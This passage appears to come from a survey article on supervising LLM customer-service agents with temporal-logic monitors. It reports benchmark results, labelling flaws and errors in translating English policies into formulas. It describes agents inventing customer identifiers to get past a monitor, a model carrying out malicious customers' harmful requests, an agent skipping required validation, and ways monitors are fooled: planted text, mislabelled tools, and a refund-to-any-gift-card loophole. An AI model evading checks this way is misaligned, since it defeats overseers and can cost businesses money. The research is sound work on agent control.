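| The agent replies "please hold" 1,000 times | Intact | Pending |
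| The agent proposes a refund without identification | The monitor blocks the call | Pending |
| The agent identifies the customer and issues the refund | Intact | Satisfied |
| The session ends without a refund | Satisfied | Violated |

The monitor can block a call that would break the safety rule, but no single call breaks the second requirement, which is a duty to respond. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a version of LTL for finite runs, in which such a duty stays open during the session and fails only if the session ends without a response, when there are no more calls to block.

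A deadline turns the duty into a safety rule, as the courier's counter did, but it may leave the agent with no permitted call. For example, the agent may have to issue a refund by the tenth call but be forbidden to issue one until the customer has proved their identity. A hostile customer can then withhold proof until the tenth call, when the deadline requires a refund that the identity rule forbids.

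### Measured effects

Kamath and colleagues used 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with another language model playing the customer. In the table, a task counts as a success only if the agent completed it and obeyed the rules. Each cell gives the percentage without Agent-C, then with it.

| Model and setting | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |
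| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |

The success figures are more informative than the compliance figures, because the theorem already implies full compliance with the formal rules. Success rates rose in every row, though for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks the gain was about as large as the variation between trials. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, which gave the unrestricted agents no credit for tasks they completed by breaking a rule. In 17 further shop scenarios with a malicious customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in about 29 per cent of cases without Agent-C and in none with it. With Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

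Blocking forbidden actions does not always help agents complete their tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) describes a study of two other models with a different monitor, which blocked up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, they often invented customer identifiers to get past the checks. Dantas and colleagues attribute Agent-C's better results to its search for a permitted alternative, but the two studies also used different models, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

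The survey by Dantas and colleagues covers 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026, 13 of them based on temporal logic. They classify five of those 13 as only translating English into formulas, four as checking plans before the agent acts, and four as enforcing rules. Another nine of the 38 studies rely on heuristics, such as a second language model's judgement, and give no formal guarantee. None of the 38 gives a formal guarantee for a whole task. Dantas and colleagues also rated the evidence for nine of the field's main claims and gave seven the lowest rating, including the claim that runtime enforcement achieves full compliance. A later check found ten apparently eligible studies that their search had missed, so the proportions are rough.

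### When the labels are wrong

A monitor checks the formula against the labels it receives. If the identification tool accepts an impostor, the history still shows *identified* followed by *refund*, so the formula holds even though the shop loses money.

Kekatos and colleagues measured how much labels matter by replaying recorded agent runs through an existing monitor. Their rules required approval before risky actions such as payments and deletions. A program assigned the labels by searching tool names for certain strings. The string "ack", meant to detect approvals, also appeared in the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. The program also counted some read-only lookups as approvals or payments. Correcting these mistakes, without changing the formulas, raised the share of successful attacks that the monitor caught from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent.

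The monitor flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" prohibited every payment. In the banking tasks, the monitor caught 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

An attacker can also tamper with the evidence behind a label. Kekatos and colleagues tried rules that check where a payee's details came from. An attacker could defeat a naive version of this check by planting a single line of text, which worked in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the lookup that produced them stopped the attack.

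Labels also have to refer to the right object. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes video for a self-driving car and must validate each intermediate result before using it. In one run the agent never validated its estimate of the camera's motion, but a format checker approved the final output. A monitor with one label for "validated" could easily pass this run. The monitor in *VIGIL* tracks which result each check applies to. In 152 test runs it caught 95.8 per cent of violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. However, it assumes a complete record of the agent's actions and cannot detect what happens inside a script that the agent runs.

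Most research on learning from temporal formulas with neural networks ignores labelling errors, according to *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024). *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) replaces each yes-or-no label with a probability. This works better for noisy sensors than for hostile users, who can retry an identity check until it errs or find a trick that fools it and use it every time.

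### From English to formulas

Shops and airlines write their policies in English, so somebody has to translate them into linear temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six language models translate 15 requirements from real software documents. The models' first attempts were correct in 63 to 83 per cent of cases.

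The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. One model produced

G((*automatic* ∧ ¬*c₁* ∧ ¬*c₂*) → X *override*),

where *c₁* and *c₂* are the two conditions and *override* means that the system permits one. This says when the system must permit an override, but never when it must refuse. If *c₁* holds, the left side of the arrow is false, so the formula demands nothing and the system may permit an override in exactly the situation the requirement excludes. The missing part is G((*c₁* ∨ *c₂*) → ¬*override*). Only 17 per cent of first attempts at this requirement were correct.

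*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 112 aerospace requirements, where models identified the basic facts well but struggled to combine them. Combining them is harder in longer formulas. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated random formulas, turned them into English and asked models to recover the originals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in about 69 per cent of cases, and in 48 per cent when it also had to connect the words to a robot's surroundings. Whenever the translation was correct and the program could build a controller, the controller satisfied the formula, so the weak point was the translation rather than the synthesis.

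Some of the measured errors come from the English sentences in the tests. Bayat and colleagues had people review the sentences that every model got wrong, and the resulting corrections raised average success by about ten percentage points. *LTLGuard* (2026) notes that one earlier evaluation marked plausible readings of ambiguous sentences as mistakes. Newer models may also do better than the ones tested.

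To catch mistakes, Bayat and colleagues' program translates each formula back into English by fixed rules and prompts the user to confirm the translation. This might not expose the override error, because "if neither condition holds, permit an override" sounds right. The user would see the error much more easily if shown a run in which *c₁* holds and the system permits an override, but the formula is still satisfied.

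### What formulas leave out

Supporters of explicit rules argue that people can read them. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025) write in *LTLCrit* that formulas are interpretable if their basic facts have a direct physical meaning. One of their rules forbids a Minecraft agent to make a wooden pickaxe when it already has one. A program can also search a set of rules for contradictions, as Xiao and colleagues' system does, but nobody can inspect the weights of a large network in this way.

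The objection is that many things people want from an agent are hard to express as LTL rules. For example, a shop may want its agent to be honest and considerate. A designer can write G ¬*misleading*, but the difficulty lies in deciding which messages are misleading, which the formula does not specify. Kekatos and colleagues place rules about the meaning of free text outside what their kind of monitor can check. Fairness is also hard to express, because "treat similar customers alike" compares one session with another, while an LTL formula is evaluated on each run separately.

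A designer can instead state such aims in ordinary language. Dantas and colleagues discuss Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a list of written principles. The principles can cover honesty and consideration, but they have no formal meaning, so two of them may conflict and nobody can prove that the model follows any of them. A designer can also use formulas to prohibit identifiable actions and written principles for the rest, but the guarantee then covers only the prohibitions.

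Even a short prohibition can be formalized incorrectly. The shop in Kamath and colleagues' tests allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their formal condition, which they call a faithful translation, accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It does not check who owns the card, so an agent could refund the money to a stranger's card and still comply, unless another rule or the refund tool checks ownership. The people who wrote the rule missed this error, but a reader can find it by comparing that one line with the policy.
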